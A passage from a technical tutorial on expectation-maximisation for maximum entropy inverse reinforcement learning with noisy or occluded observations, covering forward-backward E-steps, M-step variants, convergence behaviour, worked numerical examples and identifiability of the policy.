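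Whether dropping D is an approximation depends on what the observer is trying to do. If the aim is the distribution with the highest entropy of all those that satisfy the constraint, the log-linear answer is only approximate. If the observer assumes from the start that the agent follows the log-linear model, as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually does, there is a different justification that never mentions D. Wang and colleagues differentiate the log-likelihood L(θ) of the readings under this model and get

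∂L/∂θₖ = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P_θ(X|ω)·φₖ(X) − Σ_X P_θ(X)·φₖ(X)

The subscript marks probabilities computed with weights θ. A log-linear model satisfies the constraint exactly when the gradient of the likelihood is zero, so the observer can look for such a model by adjusting θ to increase the likelihood.

### A lower bound to climb

The log-likelihood is hard to maximise directly, because it has a sum inside the logarithm:

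L(θ) = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · log Σ_X P(ω|X)·P_θ(X)

EM replaces it with a simpler function that is never larger. Let θ′ be the current weights, and P_θ′(X|ω) the probabilities of the hidden trajectories under them. Multiplying and dividing by these probabilities changes nothing:

log P_θ(ω) = log Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · [ P(ω|X)·P_θ(X) / P_θ′(X|ω) ]

The right side is now the logarithm of a weighted average. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Hence

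log P_θ(ω) ≥ Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · log [ P(ω|X)·P_θ(X) / P_θ′(X|ω) ]

At θ = θ′ the bracket equals P_θ′(ω) for every X, so there is nothing to average and the two sides are equal. Averaging over the readings and splitting the logarithm into three parts gives

L(θ) ≥ U(θ′) + Q(θ,θ′) + H(θ′)

U(θ′) = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · log P(ω|X)

Q(θ,θ′) = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · log P_θ(X)

H(θ′) = −Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · log P_θ′(X|ω)

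Only Q contains the new weights θ. The logarithm of the observation model appears only in U, so it drops out of the maximisation. The observer still needs P(ω|X) to compute the probabilities P_θ′(X|ω) in Q by Bayes' rule, but can then refit the reward without using the observation model again. An observer who also had to learn the sensor's error rates could not drop U, and we return to that case later.

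The bound also implies that a round cannot lower L. The two sides are equal at θ′, so a new θ that raises Q raises L by at least as much.

Substituting the log-linear model into Q gives

Q(θ,θ′) = Σₖ θₖφ̂ₖ − log Z(θ), where φ̂ₖ = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω)·φₖ(X)

This is the log-likelihood from ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the estimate φ̂ₖ in place of the counted average of feature k. φ̂ₖ is constant while the observer holds θ′ fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that maximising Q is the same as solving the ordinary maximum entropy problem with φ̂ₖ as the target. This problem has at most one best distribution, whereas the original constraint can have several separate solutions.

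### The E-step

The E-step computes φ̂ₖ. The feature totals are sums over steps, so the observer only needs the probability of each state-action pair at each step, which the forward and backward passes of the hidden Markov model provide. Summing over every trajectory instead is impractical even in small problems. Shahryari (2016), in the master's thesis *Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Noisy Observations*, gives the example of 5 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, which allow 10¹² trajectories. Shahryari concludes that an exact calculation is out of reach, but this is true only if the trajectories have to be listed.

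Take one recording with readings ω₀, …, ωₙ. The forward pass computes αₜ(s,a), the probability of the readings up to step t together with the agent being in s and taking a:

α₀(s,a) = P(s₀=s) · P(a|s) · P(ω₀|s,a)

αₜ₊₁(s′,a′) = P(ωₜ₊₁|s′,a′) · P(a′|s′) · Σ_{s,a} αₜ(s,a)·T(s′|s,a)

The backward pass computes βₜ(s,a), the probability of all later readings given that the agent takes a in s at step t:

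βₙ(s,a) = 1

βₜ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) · Σ_{a′} P(a′|s′)·P(ωₜ₊₁|s′,a′)·βₜ₊₁(s′,a′)

Multiplying the two and dividing by the probability of the whole recording gives the weight of each pair:

wₜ(s,a) = αₜ(s,a)·βₜ(s,a) / Σ_{s,a} αₙ(s,a)

Then φ̂ₖ is the average over recordings of Σₜ Σ_{s,a} wₜ(s,a)·φₖ(s,a). With a discount factor, step t also gets the weight γᵗ. Both passes use the current policy P(a|s), so the observer has to repeat them whenever the M-step changes the policy. The denominator is the likelihood of the recording, so the observer can check that the likelihood is rising without extra computation.

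The sum over transitions takes most of the computation. If every state can lead to every other, each pass takes on the order of n·|S|²·|A| multiplications, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. That is fewer than a thousand in the example with 10¹² trajectories. On a grid, each pass takes less computation because each action leads to only a few neighbouring cells.

The same algorithm handles occlusion. If the drone sees the fugitive at step t, P(ωₜ|s,a) is 1 for the state-action pair it saw and 0 for all others. If the drone sees nobody, the probability is 1 for every pair in the forest and 0 elsewhere.

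### When there is too much to sum over

The two passes handle long trajectories well but large numbers of states badly. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) studies a robot that watches two others patrol a corridor, mostly out of its sight. The patrollers get in each other's way, so the observer must consider their positions jointly. One robot with 100 hidden positions and 4 actions has 400 possible position-action pairs at each step, and two such robots have 160,000 combinations.

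Bogert and Doshi replace the exact sum with Gibbs sampling, which draws complete trajectories at random in proportion to their probability. The observer first fills in the hidden steps by following the transitions and the current policy. It then redraws one hidden state or action at a time, keeping everything else fixed. For a single agent with a noisy sensor, the probabilities for the redraw are

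P(sₜ | the rest) ∝ T(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) · P(aₜ|sₜ) · P(ωₜ|sₜ,aₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

P(aₜ | the rest) ∝ P(aₜ|sₜ) · P(ωₜ|sₜ,aₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Each redraw depends only on the neighbouring steps, so it takes little computation. After many redraws, each trajectory should appear with a frequency close to P_θ′(X|ω). The average feature totals of the sampled trajectories then replace φ̂ₖ, and the M-step is unchanged.

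Because robots move so predictably, the sampler can stay near its first guess for a long time. If a robot was in cell 3 one step ago and will be in cell 5 one step from now, it must be in cell 4 now, and no single redraw can move it. Bogert and Doshi therefore redraw several variables at once, as a block. A block can be the state and action of one robot, those of both robots, or three consecutive steps of one robot, with the forward and backward passes inside the block. Larger blocks make it easier for the sampler to move away from its first guess but take longer to compute. The smallest block, one robot's state and action at one step, worked best under their time limit. They also restart the sampler repeatedly and stop when the average over restarts settles.

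Sampling also affects the stopping rule. Random error in φ̂ₖ may make Q fall from one round to the next even if nothing is wrong, so Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, fixes the number of rounds in advance rather than testing whether Q has converged. Bogert and Doshi run at most seven rounds.

### The M-step

The M-step fits new weights θ to the trajectories, using the E-step's weighting of them. There are two ways to do this, and both use soft value iteration as an inner loop.

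One is to match the expected features. For a trial θ, the observer runs soft value iteration to get the policy, and then computes how often an agent with this policy would be in each state:

μ₀(s) = P(s₀=s)

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ_{s,a} μₜ(s)·P(a|s)·T(s′|s,a)

The policy's expected total of feature k is Σₜ Σ_{s,a} μₜ(s)·P(a|s)·φₖ(s,a), with the same discounting as φ̂ₖ. The observer raises θₖ if φ̂ₖ is larger than this total and lowers θₖ if φ̂ₖ is smaller, then solves the decision problem again. This is the ordinary gradient step with φ̂ₖ in place of the counted features. Wang and colleagues instead use iterative scaling, which adds (1/b)·log(φ̂ₖ / expected total) to each θₖ when the features are non-negative and their totals always add up to the same number b. A few updates per round are usually enough, since the M-step only has to raise Q for the likelihood to rise.

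The observer can also maximise Q directly. The starting and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so apart from a constant

Q(θ,θ′) = Σₜ Σ_{s,a} wₜ(s,a)·log P_θ(a|s)

averaged over recordings. This amounts to fitting a policy to a data set in which each state-action pair counts as a fraction of an example. The derivative is

∂Q/∂θₖ = Σₜ Σ_{s,a} [ wₜ(s,a) − wₜ(s)·P_θ(a|s) ] · Fₖ(s,a)

where wₜ(s) = Σₐ wₜ(s,a), and Fₖ(s,a) is the expected total of feature k from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The bracket compares how often the agent seems to have taken an action with how often the policy would take it in the same state. Fₖ obeys the same kind of recursion as the values in soft value iteration, so the observer can compute both in one sweep.

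Feature matching uses the states that the new policy would visit, whereas the direct form uses the states that the agent probably visited. The two give the same θ if transitions are deterministic, the starting state is known and there is no discounting. Otherwise they can differ, which affects the guarantee that the likelihood rises.

Bogert and Doshi use a third version, which replaces μₜ with the E-step frequencies wₜ(s) because computing μₜ took up most of the M-step in long recordings. The gradient is then the same as in the direct form, but with φₖ(s,a) in place of Fₖ(s,a), so an action gets credit only for the features at its own step and none for what it leads to. For a feature that depends on the state alone, this gradient is always zero. Their patrolling robots avoid the problem because all their features involve an action, such as moving on or turning round at a certain spot. The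 shortcut would not work for a fugitive rewarded for being in a safe house.

### The whole procedure

The observer needs the readings from N recordings, the starting probabilities P(s₀), the transitions T, the observation model P(ω|s,a), the features φₖ, the discount factor and a small tolerance ε.

1. Set the current weights θ′ to zero or to random values.
2. Run soft value iteration with θ′ to get the policy P(a|s).
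3. E-step: for each recording, compute αₜ forwards and βₜ backwards with this policy, and from them the weights wₜ(s,a). If there are too many combinations, draw trajectories by Gibbs sampling instead.
4. Add up wₜ(s,a)·φₖ(s,a) over steps and pairs, and average over the N recordings to get φ̂ₖ.
5. M-step: set θ = θ′. Then repeat the following until the expected features are within ε of φ̂ₖ:
   - run soft value iteration with θ to get a trial policy;
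   - compute μₜ(s) forwards, and from it the expected total of each feature;
   - add a small multiple of (φ̂ₖ − expected total) to each θₖ.
6. If no θₖ differs from θ′ₖ by more than ε, stop and return θ and its policy. Otherwise set θ′ = θ and go back to step 2. (With sampling, stop after a fixed number of rounds.)
7. Repeat the whole run from several random starting points and choose one of the results.

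In the direct form of the M-step, the observer replaces the second and third parts of step 5 with the derivative of Q and repeats until that derivative is close to zero.

In step 7, Wang and colleagues keep the run with the highest entropy, as their principle requires. Fitting by maximum likelihood would instead mean keeping the run under which the readings are most probable. Bogert and colleagues (2016) also choose by entropy, with ten restarts in their drone experiment. They state as a theorem that the reward with the highest likelihood also gives the highest entropy subject to the constraint. Wang and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that every flat point of the likelihood satisfies the constraint. When there are several flat points, the one with the highest likelihood need not have the highest entropy.

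For a log-linear model, the entropy takes almost no extra computation. At the end of a run it equals log Z(θ) − Σₖ θₖφ̂ₖ, and the observer has already computed both terms.

### The fork, worked by hand

At the fork there are no transitions to consider. The forward pass is Bayes' rule for a single report, and soft value iteration reduces to p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). Starting from θ = 0, which is p = 0.5, the E-step gives the same probabilities of a left turn as before, 0.727 after a report of "left" and 0.222 after a report of "right". Their average over the 100 reports is φ̂ = 0.576. The function to maximise is

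Q(θ,0) = 0.576·θ − log(1 + e^θ)

Its derivative is 0.576 − e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which is zero when the model's p equals 0.576. Matching the feature is therefore equivalent to maximising Q here, and gives θ = log(0.576/0.424) = 0.305.

The second round uses p = 0.576 as the policy. The probability that the agent went left after a report of "left" rises to 0.784, and the probability that it went right after a report of "right" falls.

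| Round | p before | Left turn after "left" | Left turn after "right" | p after | θ after | Log-likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.727 | 0.222 | 0.576 | 0.305 | −63.78 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.784 | 0.279 | 0.632 | 0.542 | −62.62 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.329 | 0.673 | 0.724 | −61.98 |
| 10 | 0.772 | 0.900 | 0.491 | 0.778 | 1.251 | −61.12 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.914 | 0.533 | 0.800 | 1.386 | −61.09 |

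The last column is the log-likelihood of the 100 reports, which was −65.80 at the start. In the first round, the total Q for all 100 reports rises by 1.15 and the log-likelihood rises by 2.02, which is more than the bound requires.

At p = 0.800 another round changes nothing, because the 70 reports of "left" count as 64 left turns and the 30 reports of "right" count as another 16. That makes 80 left turns in 100 episodes, the share the policy already predicts. The weight is θ = log 4, the value the observer found earlier by maximising the likelihood directly.

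## Does the algorithm converge, and to what?

At the fork, EM moved from p = 0.5 to p = 0.80, the value that makes the 100 reports most probable. The fork is an easy case because its likelihood has only one peak. In harder problems, EM can stop at a lower peak, push the weights towards infinity, or stay at a point that is not a peak. Even then, the readings never become less probable from one round to the next, provided that the E-step is exact and the M-step raises Q.

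### Why the likelihood cannot fall

The lower bound of the previous section already implies this, but an exact identity also shows where the gain comes from. By Bayes' rule, every trajectory X that could have produced ω satisfies

log P_θ(ω) = log P(ω|X) + log P_θ(X) − log P_θ(X|ω)

Average both sides over X, using the old probabilities P_θ′(X|ω), and then over the readings. Subtracting the same expression at θ = θ′ removes the observation model and leaves

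L(θ) − L(θ′) = [ Q(θ,θ′) − Q(θ′,θ′) ] + Σ_ω P̃(ω)·KL(ω)

KL(ω) = Σ_X P_θ′(X|ω) · log [ P_θ′(X|ω) / P_θ(X|ω) ]

KL(ω) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and the new interpretation of ω. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative, so L rises by at least as much as Q. In the first round at the fork, the log-likelihood rose by 2.02, of which 0.87 came from the change in how the observer interprets the reports.

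### Where the rounds can end

KL(ω) has its minimum, zero, at θ = θ′, so its slope there is zero and L has the same slope as Q. If the M-step leaves the weights unchanged, the slope of the likelihood must therefore be zero at that point. The point can be the global maximum, a lower local maximum, a saddle point or a local minimum.

EM never lowers the log-likelihood, which cannot exceed zero for discrete readings, so the log-likelihood must converge. The weights may not converge, but in 1983 the statistician C. F. Jeff Wu gave conditions under which each of their limit points is a flat point of the likelihood. The main conditions are that Q is continuous in both arguments and that the set of weights whose likelihood is at least the starting value is closed and bounded. If the likelihood also has only one flat point and a mild further condition holds, EM converges to the maximum.

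Even at the fork, θ can grow without bound. Suppose the sensor reports "left" 85 times out of 100. An agent that always goes left produces only 80 such reports on average, so the likelihood is highest at p = 1, which corresponds to an infinite θ. Near that limit, each round of EM multiplies the estimated chance of a right turn by 0.84 and adds about 0.17 to θ. Such data are not rare, since an agent that always goes left will produce 80 or more "left" reports in over half of all samples of 100. In these cases the policy converges, but the reward does not unless the observer caps the weights.

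Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, notes that bounded weights can also fail to converge, because they can cycle or keep drifting among a continuum of points. Noll studies when the weights themselves converge, under hypotheses such as "definability", which roughly means that the log-likelihood does not oscillate endlessly. With finitely many states and steps, L(θ) meets this hypothesis because it is a finite combination of exponentials and logarithms, but this does not guarantee that the weights stay finite.

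None of these results guarantees that EM finds the global maximum of the likelihood. *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* addresses the problem that the stationary points EM finds "may be far from any maximizer" by analysing EM from every starting point for data drawn from two Gaussians. Few models are simple enough for such an analysis. Even the global maximum is only the best fit to the sample and may differ from the true parameters.

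### The two M-steps when actions have uncertain results

The proof requires an M-step that raises Q. The direct M-step does this, but feature matching does so reliably only when transitions are deterministic.

To see the difference, let Gₖ(s) be the expected total of feature k from state s onwards under the policy for θ. This is also the slope of V(s) with respect to θₖ. (When the number of steps is fixed, it depends on how many are left.) In the derivative of Q from the previous section, replace Fₖ(s,a) by φₖ(s,a) + Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)·Gₖ(s′) and collect terms. With a known starting state and no discounting, the result is

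∂Q/∂θₖ = ( φ̂ₖ − expected total of feature k ) + Σₜ Δₜ

Δₜ = Σ_{s,a} wₜ(s,a) · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)·Gₖ(s′) − Σ_s′ wₜ₊₁(s′)·Gₖ(s′)

Feature matching sets the first bracket to zero and ignores Δₜ. The first part of Δₜ depends on where the agent's actions lead on average, and the second depends on where they actually led, as estimated from the readings. If each action has one certain result, the two parts are equal and Δₜ is zero. Otherwise Δₜ measures the effect of chance on the outcomes, which feature matching wrongly treats as evidence of the agent's preferences.

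This can happen even when the observer sees everything. Suppose the left road at the fork leads to a market half the time and to a dead end the other half. The agent gets reward θ for reaching the market and 0 otherwise, so going left is worth θ/2 on average. In 100 episodes, the agent goes left 60 times and reaches the market 35 times, five more than expected. The only feature is reaching the market, and its expectation is p/2, where p is the probability of going left. Feature matching sets p/2 = 0.35, which gives p = 0.70 and θ = 1.69. The direct M-step uses only the agent's choices and gives p = 0.60 and θ = 0.81. If the observer starts at θ = 0.81 and runs one round with feature matching, the log-likelihood falls by 2.26, which makes the data about a tenth as probable as before.

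With unlimited data, the problem disappears at the true weights because the inferred next states, averaged over all readings, occur exactly as often as the transition probabilities predict. Δₜ therefore averages to zero, and both M-steps leave the true weights unchanged. In a finite sample, the two M-steps generally have different fixed points.

The derivation by Bogert and colleagues in 2016 uses a log-linear model without transition probabilities, but the fugitive in their drone problem moves as intended only 90 percent of the time. In 2022, Bogert and colleagues proved their bound for the same log-linear model, then applied feature matching to a fugitive whose moves can fail. The methods may still work well on these problems, but the proof doesn't cover them, so an observer who uses feature matching should check the likelihood after every round.

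In the direct M-step, Q can have several peaks in θ when chance plays a part, because Δₜ introduces differences between values of V. The observer may then fail to find the best θ in a round, but any θ that raises Q is enough for the guarantee.

### How many rounds it takes

Near the limit, each round multiplies the remaining error by a nearly constant factor equal to the share of information that is missing. Information here means how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the observer at the fork could see the turns, each episode would contribute 1/(p(1 − p)) = 6.25 units of information about p, with p = 0.80. A sensor report contributes only 0.5²/(0.7 × 0.3) = 1.19 units, or 19 percent of that. The other 81 percent is missing, so each round leaves 81 percent of the error, and gaining another correct decimal place takes about eleven rounds.

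A better sensor improves the estimate and also speeds up the algorithm. The table gives the factor for four sensors, again with p = 0.80.

| Chance of "left" after a left turn | Chance of "left" after a right turn | Share of error left by each round | Rounds for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.992 | about 280 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | never |

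Slow convergence also makes the usual rule of stopping when p barely changes misleading. If each round leaves a fraction r of the error, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last step. This factor is 4 for the fork's usual sensor and 122 for the third sensor in the table. With the third sensor, a run that stops once p changes by less than 0.001 per round can still be 0.12 away from its limit.

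With several weights, the combination that the readings give the least information about limits how fast EM converges. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran EM under a time limit on the problem of the two patrolling robots. It timed out in more than half of the runs when most of the corridor was hidden, and in 10 percent when the observer could see all of it. Missing information probably accounts for only part of this difference, because hidden steps also make each E-step slower.

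### Three positions and two answers

Bogert and Kothe claim a stronger guarantee for uncertain maximum entropy, but a small calculation shows that their argument is wrong. They argue that the search space is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its points. If it were, the solution would be unique, and EM started from the uniform distribution could not stop at a local optimum.

Suppose an agent picks one of three positions in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the only feature is the position's number. With θ = log 2, each position is twice as likely as the one before, so the probabilities are (1, 2, 4)/7. Screens hide both ends of the row, so the observer sees the agent only when it is in the middle. With unlimited data, the observer learns only that the agent is in the middle 2/7 of the time.

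The mirror image (4, 2, 1)/7, with θ = −log 2, also puts the agent in the middle 2/7 of the time. It is log-linear too, so it fits the data just as well. No other log-linear distribution fits. The average of the two, (5, 4, 5)/14, reproduces the readings but is not log-linear, because with evenly spaced features the square of the middle probability must equal the product of the outer two, and 16 is not 25. The search space therefore consists of two separate points and is not convex. Reproducing the readings is a linear requirement and would leave the space convex, so the non-convexity comes from requiring the log-linear form. The paper's appendix on its experiments also describes the same program as non-convex.

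Suppose EM starts from the uniform distribution, θ = 0. If the observer sees the agent, the agent is at position 2. If not, positions 1 and 3 are equally likely, so the average position is again 2. The E-step therefore gives φ̂ = 2, which is already the average under the uniform distribution, so EM stops in the first round.

| θ | Probabilities | Chance of the middle | Log-likelihood per reading | Entropy |
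|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log 2 | (4, 2, 1)/7 | 0.286 | −0.5983 | 0.956 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1)/3 | 0.333 | −0.6035 | 1.099 |
| log 2 | (1, 2, 4)/7 | 0.286 | −0.5983 | 0.956 |

EM has stopped at a local minimum of the likelihood. The chance of seeing the agent in the middle is 1/(1 + e^θ + e^−θ), which is largest at θ = 0 and falls towards the correct 2/7 as θ moves away from 0 in either direction. With 700 readings in the correct proportions, either of the other two answers makes the data 39 times as probable as the uniform distribution does.

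A run that starts slightly away from θ = 0 does escape it, but slowly. Near θ = 0, each round multiplies θ by 15/14. From θ = 0.01 the first step is only 0.0007, so a run with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop at once and report convergence.

The same example disproves a conjecture in another version of Bogert and Kothe's argument. The conjecture was that, unless the sensor is completely uninformative, whenever a distribution satisfies the feature constraint but doesn't reproduce the readings, another distribution with higher entropy satisfies the constraint and reproduces them. Here the uniform distribution satisfies the constraint but doesn't reproduce the readings, since it predicts the middle 1/3 of the time instead of 2/7. The uniform distribution already has the highest possible entropy, so no such alternative exists.

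Wang and colleagues warned in 2012 that the constraint makes the feasible set non-convex and that there may be no unique maximum. They also credit the statistician Radford Neal with noticing a similar problem in their example of people's heights. If everyone's height follows the same bell curve and the group labels are assigned by coin toss, the constraint is satisfied and the entropy is at its maximum. They exclude this solution by requiring the label and the height to depend on each other. This requirement does not help with the three positions, where what is hidden already depends on what is visible, because the agent can be at position 1 or 3 only when it is out of sight.

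### Choosing among restarts

If restarts at the three positions return all three rows of the table, choosing the solution with the highest entropy selects the uniform distribution, the only one that does not fit the data. Choosing the solution with the highest likelihood would rule it out.

Arora and colleagues choose by entropy, and repeat the 2016 claim by Bogert and colleagues that the highest entropy and the highest likelihood coincide. At the three positions, however, the highest entropy coincides with a minimum of the likelihood.

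Wang and colleagues report that their entropy rule generally gave better estimates than maximum likelihood on small samples, where the best-fitting model may be fitting noise. When the signal probabilities are known exactly, Bogert and Kothe use a safer version of the rule. They run the solver from ten starting points, discard any solution that does not reproduce the signal frequencies, and keep the remaining solution with the highest entropy. This filter removes the uniform distribution from the table. With finite data, an observer could similarly use entropy to choose among the runs whose likelihood is close to the best.

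Random starts reduce the danger because they almost never land exactly on zero. However, zero is a natural default, and a loose tolerance can stop a run that begins near it. Neither rule can choose between θ = log 2 and θ = −log 2, because they tie on both criteria. An observer who picks the wrong one will go to position 1 when position 3 is best, an inverse learning error of 2·log 2, or about 1.39. The next section examines whether the readings allow only one answer.

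### Starting close to the truth

Even if the true parameters are a peak of the likelihood, EM may miss them from a close start, because a finite sample can produce small, accidental peaks nearby. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu dealt with this in 2017 by first studying population EM, an imaginary version of EM with unlimited data. If population EM moves closer to the truth in every round, real EM does too, apart from a small error that the finite sample adds each time. Later work extended the approach to Baum-Welch, the standard form of EM for hidden Markov models.

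Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, applied it to an agent with a hidden plan. The observer sees every state and action, but not which of several sub-policies, called options, the agent is following, or when it switches. The observer has to learn how the agent chooses options, how it acts within each one and when it ends one. Write θ* for the true parameters, θₙ for the estimate after n rounds, and Δ for the largest error that the finite sample adds in one round. If the start is within a certain distance of θ* and the recording is long enough, then with high probability

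‖θₙ − θ*‖ ≤ κⁿ·‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + Δ/(1 − κ)

The first term is the remaining initial error, which shrinks to zero with more rounds if κ is below 1. The second term shrinks only with more data, not with more rounds.

In the fork example, κ is 0.81 near p = 0.80, as calculated earlier. With 100 reports, sampling error typically shifts one update of p by 0.017. Dividing this by 1 − 0.81 gives 0.09, the standard error of the likelihood estimate.

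The theorem assumes that the agent follows a policy of the assumed form, that every choice has a positive probability, and that these probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. The recording must start after the agent has settled into its long-run behaviour. The M-step must have a unique solution near the true parameters, and the population version of Q, computed at the true parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least λ. Then κ = γ/λ, where γ measures how much the slope of Q changes when the E-step uses slightly wrong parameters. Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that κ < 1 is hard to verify in practice. To ensure that the agent gradually forgets its past, they also had to give it a small probability of drawing an option at random whenever it would normally keep its current one.

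Zhang and Paschalidis tested the method on a row of four states, where an agent has two options, one for heading to each end. They started each of three parameters 0.1 below its true value and averaged the results over 50 recordings at each of three lengths, from 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The error fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave better estimates. But after about 300 rounds the average error rose slightly before levelling off, because some runs had drifted to flat points of the likelihood where the estimates were poor. The likelihood can keep rising while the estimate moves away from the truth, so they suggest that stopping early could help.

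Some of this carries over to hidden states. A softmax policy with finite weights gives every action a positive probability and varies smoothly with θ. Many independent recordings from the same starting distribution would remove the need for settled behaviour, because the observer could average over them. Other assumptions are harder to meet. On a grid, most transitions have probability zero, so the influence of earlier states may not fade as the proof requires. If two rewards produce the same policy, as r and r′ do, Q is flat between them, so the required minimum curvature does not exist. The theorem also assumes that the M-step maximises Q, so it doesn't cover feature matching when transitions are stochastic.

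Even a full proof would guarantee convergence only from starting points near the true θ. At the three positions, each round of population EM multiplies the distance to the true value, θ = log 2, by 0.86 when the estimate is close to it, but the same happens near θ = −log 2. An observer who starts at θ = −0.1 will therefore converge steadily to the wrong value, −log 2.

### Learning from one session after another

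Each round of EM reprocesses every recording, which is slow for an observer that must act while new data are still arriving. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, avoid this for hidden options by updating a running summary after each state-action pair and then discarding the pair. They describe the EM method their algorithm is based on as finding only a local maximum of the likelihood.

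Arora and colleagues do something similar for occlusion, and state error bounds. Learning proceeds in sessions, each with a few new trajectories. Session i starts from the previous weights, estimates the feature totals of its own mᵢ trajectories, and combines them with the stored average from the m earlier ones:

φ̂ₖ(1:i) = [ m·φ̂ₖ(1:i−1) + mᵢ·φ̂ₖ(i) ] / (m + mᵢ)

The stored average never changes afterwards, so the observer doesn't reinterpret old recordings when the policy improves. In their tests, the incremental version still became about as accurate as the one that reprocesses everything. Leaving old recordings as first interpreted could matter more with a poor sensor. At the fork, with one report per session, the influence of the first guess fades only in proportion to i^−0.19 near the limit, where i is the number of sessions, so reducing it tenfold takes about 180,000 times as many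 sessions.

Their first result is that the likelihood rises from session to session once past data far outnumber new data. This can only be approximately true, because the data change as well as the weights. Suppose an observer who sees the fork perfectly has counted 70 left turns in 100. If the next turn is to the right, the best possible average log-likelihood falls from −0.611 to −0.617.

The second result concerns full visibility. If the true weights lie between 0 and 1, then after N trajectories the average log-likelihood of the data under the true weights exceeds that under the learned weights by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

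δ = 2K·exp( −N·ε²·(1 − γ)² / (2K²) )

K is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. For the patrol problem's six features, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3.9 million trajectories. However, when transitions are deterministic and the fit is exact, the learned weights maximise the likelihood by definition. The true weights therefore cannot have a higher likelihood on the same data, so the inequality always holds. The inequality also concerns only the likelihood, so it does not bound the error in the reward or the policy.

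The third result extends the bound to occlusion, where the E-step estimates the hidden parts from M sampled trajectories. The permitted loss grows to ε + 2K·ε_s, where ε_s is the error in the estimated feature totals, and the chance of failure grows by

δ_s = 2K·exp( −2·(1 − γ)²·ε_s²·M )

This formula assumes that the samples come from the true distribution of the hidden parts. If they did, the observer could make the error as small as it likes by drawing more of them. But the observer draws them using the weights learned so far, which may be wrong. At the three positions with θ = 0, the estimated average position is 2, whereas the true average is 17/7, or about 2.43. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of 2 more precise but doesn't correct this difference.

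## When can the observations determine the policy at all?

At the three positions, unlimited readings would not help the observer choose between θ = log 2 and θ = −log 2, because both produce exactly the same readings. A policy is identifiable if no other policy that the model allows gives the readings the same distribution. Assume for now that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the sensor's error rates. (Without the error rates, a consistent agent behind a poor sensor can look the same as an erratic agent behind a better one, as *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows.)

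The observations may not determine how often the agent was in each state. Even if they do, the states may not determine the agent's actions. The policy never determines the reward without further assumptions.

There is no quick general test for whether the observations determine the policy. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, note that most published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be identifiable. They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a model is identifiable using memory that grows polynomially with the model's size, though it may need exponential time. For some simple families of models, they also prove that the problem is at least as hard as the hardest problems in coNP, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Their framework applies when the observer puts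 no restrictions on the policy, because the probability of moving between two hidden states, Σₐ P(a|s)·T(s′|s,a), is a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities.

### From readings to states

Start with a single step. Put the probabilities P(X) into a vector w and the probabilities P(ω) into a vector y. Let A be the matrix of sensor probabilities P(ω|X), with one row for each reading and one column for each X. Then

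A·w = y

Suppose a nonzero vector n satisfies A·n = 0. If w explains the readings, so does w + c·n, for any c that keeps the probabilities non-negative. Such vectors are the nonzero vectors in the null space of A, and they always exist when there are fewer distinct readings than hidden values.

Bogert and Kothe give an example with three outcomes and two signals. The first signal appears with probability 0.95, 0.55 or 0.95, depending on the outcome, and the observer receives it 90 percent of the time. Since the first and third outcomes have the same rate,

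0.95·(1 − w₂) + 0.55·w₂ = 0.9

which gives w₂ = 0.125. The other two probabilities add up to 0.875, but the signals contain nothing about how to divide this between them. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 0, −1).

To divide it, the observer needs an assumption. In the example, the only feature is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the others, so every log-linear distribution makes the second and third outcomes equally likely. The third probability is then also 0.125, and the full answer is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). But the feature could have marked a different outcome:

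| Outcome marked by the feature | Probabilities | Chance of the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) | 0.9 |
| Second | (0.4375, 0.125, 0.4375) | 0.9 |
| Third | (0.125, 0.125, 0.75) | 0.9 |

All three answers fit the signals perfectly, so an observer who chose the wrong feature could not discover the mistake from any amount of data. Each feature gives a unique answer, but whether the first outcome is the most common or one of the two rarest depends on the feature rather than the data.

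### Counting signals and weights

The same reasoning largely explains why only about 57 percent of Bogert and Kothe's runs on random problems were nearly exact. Each problem had one to nine random yes-or-no features and, for most sensors, two to ten signals.

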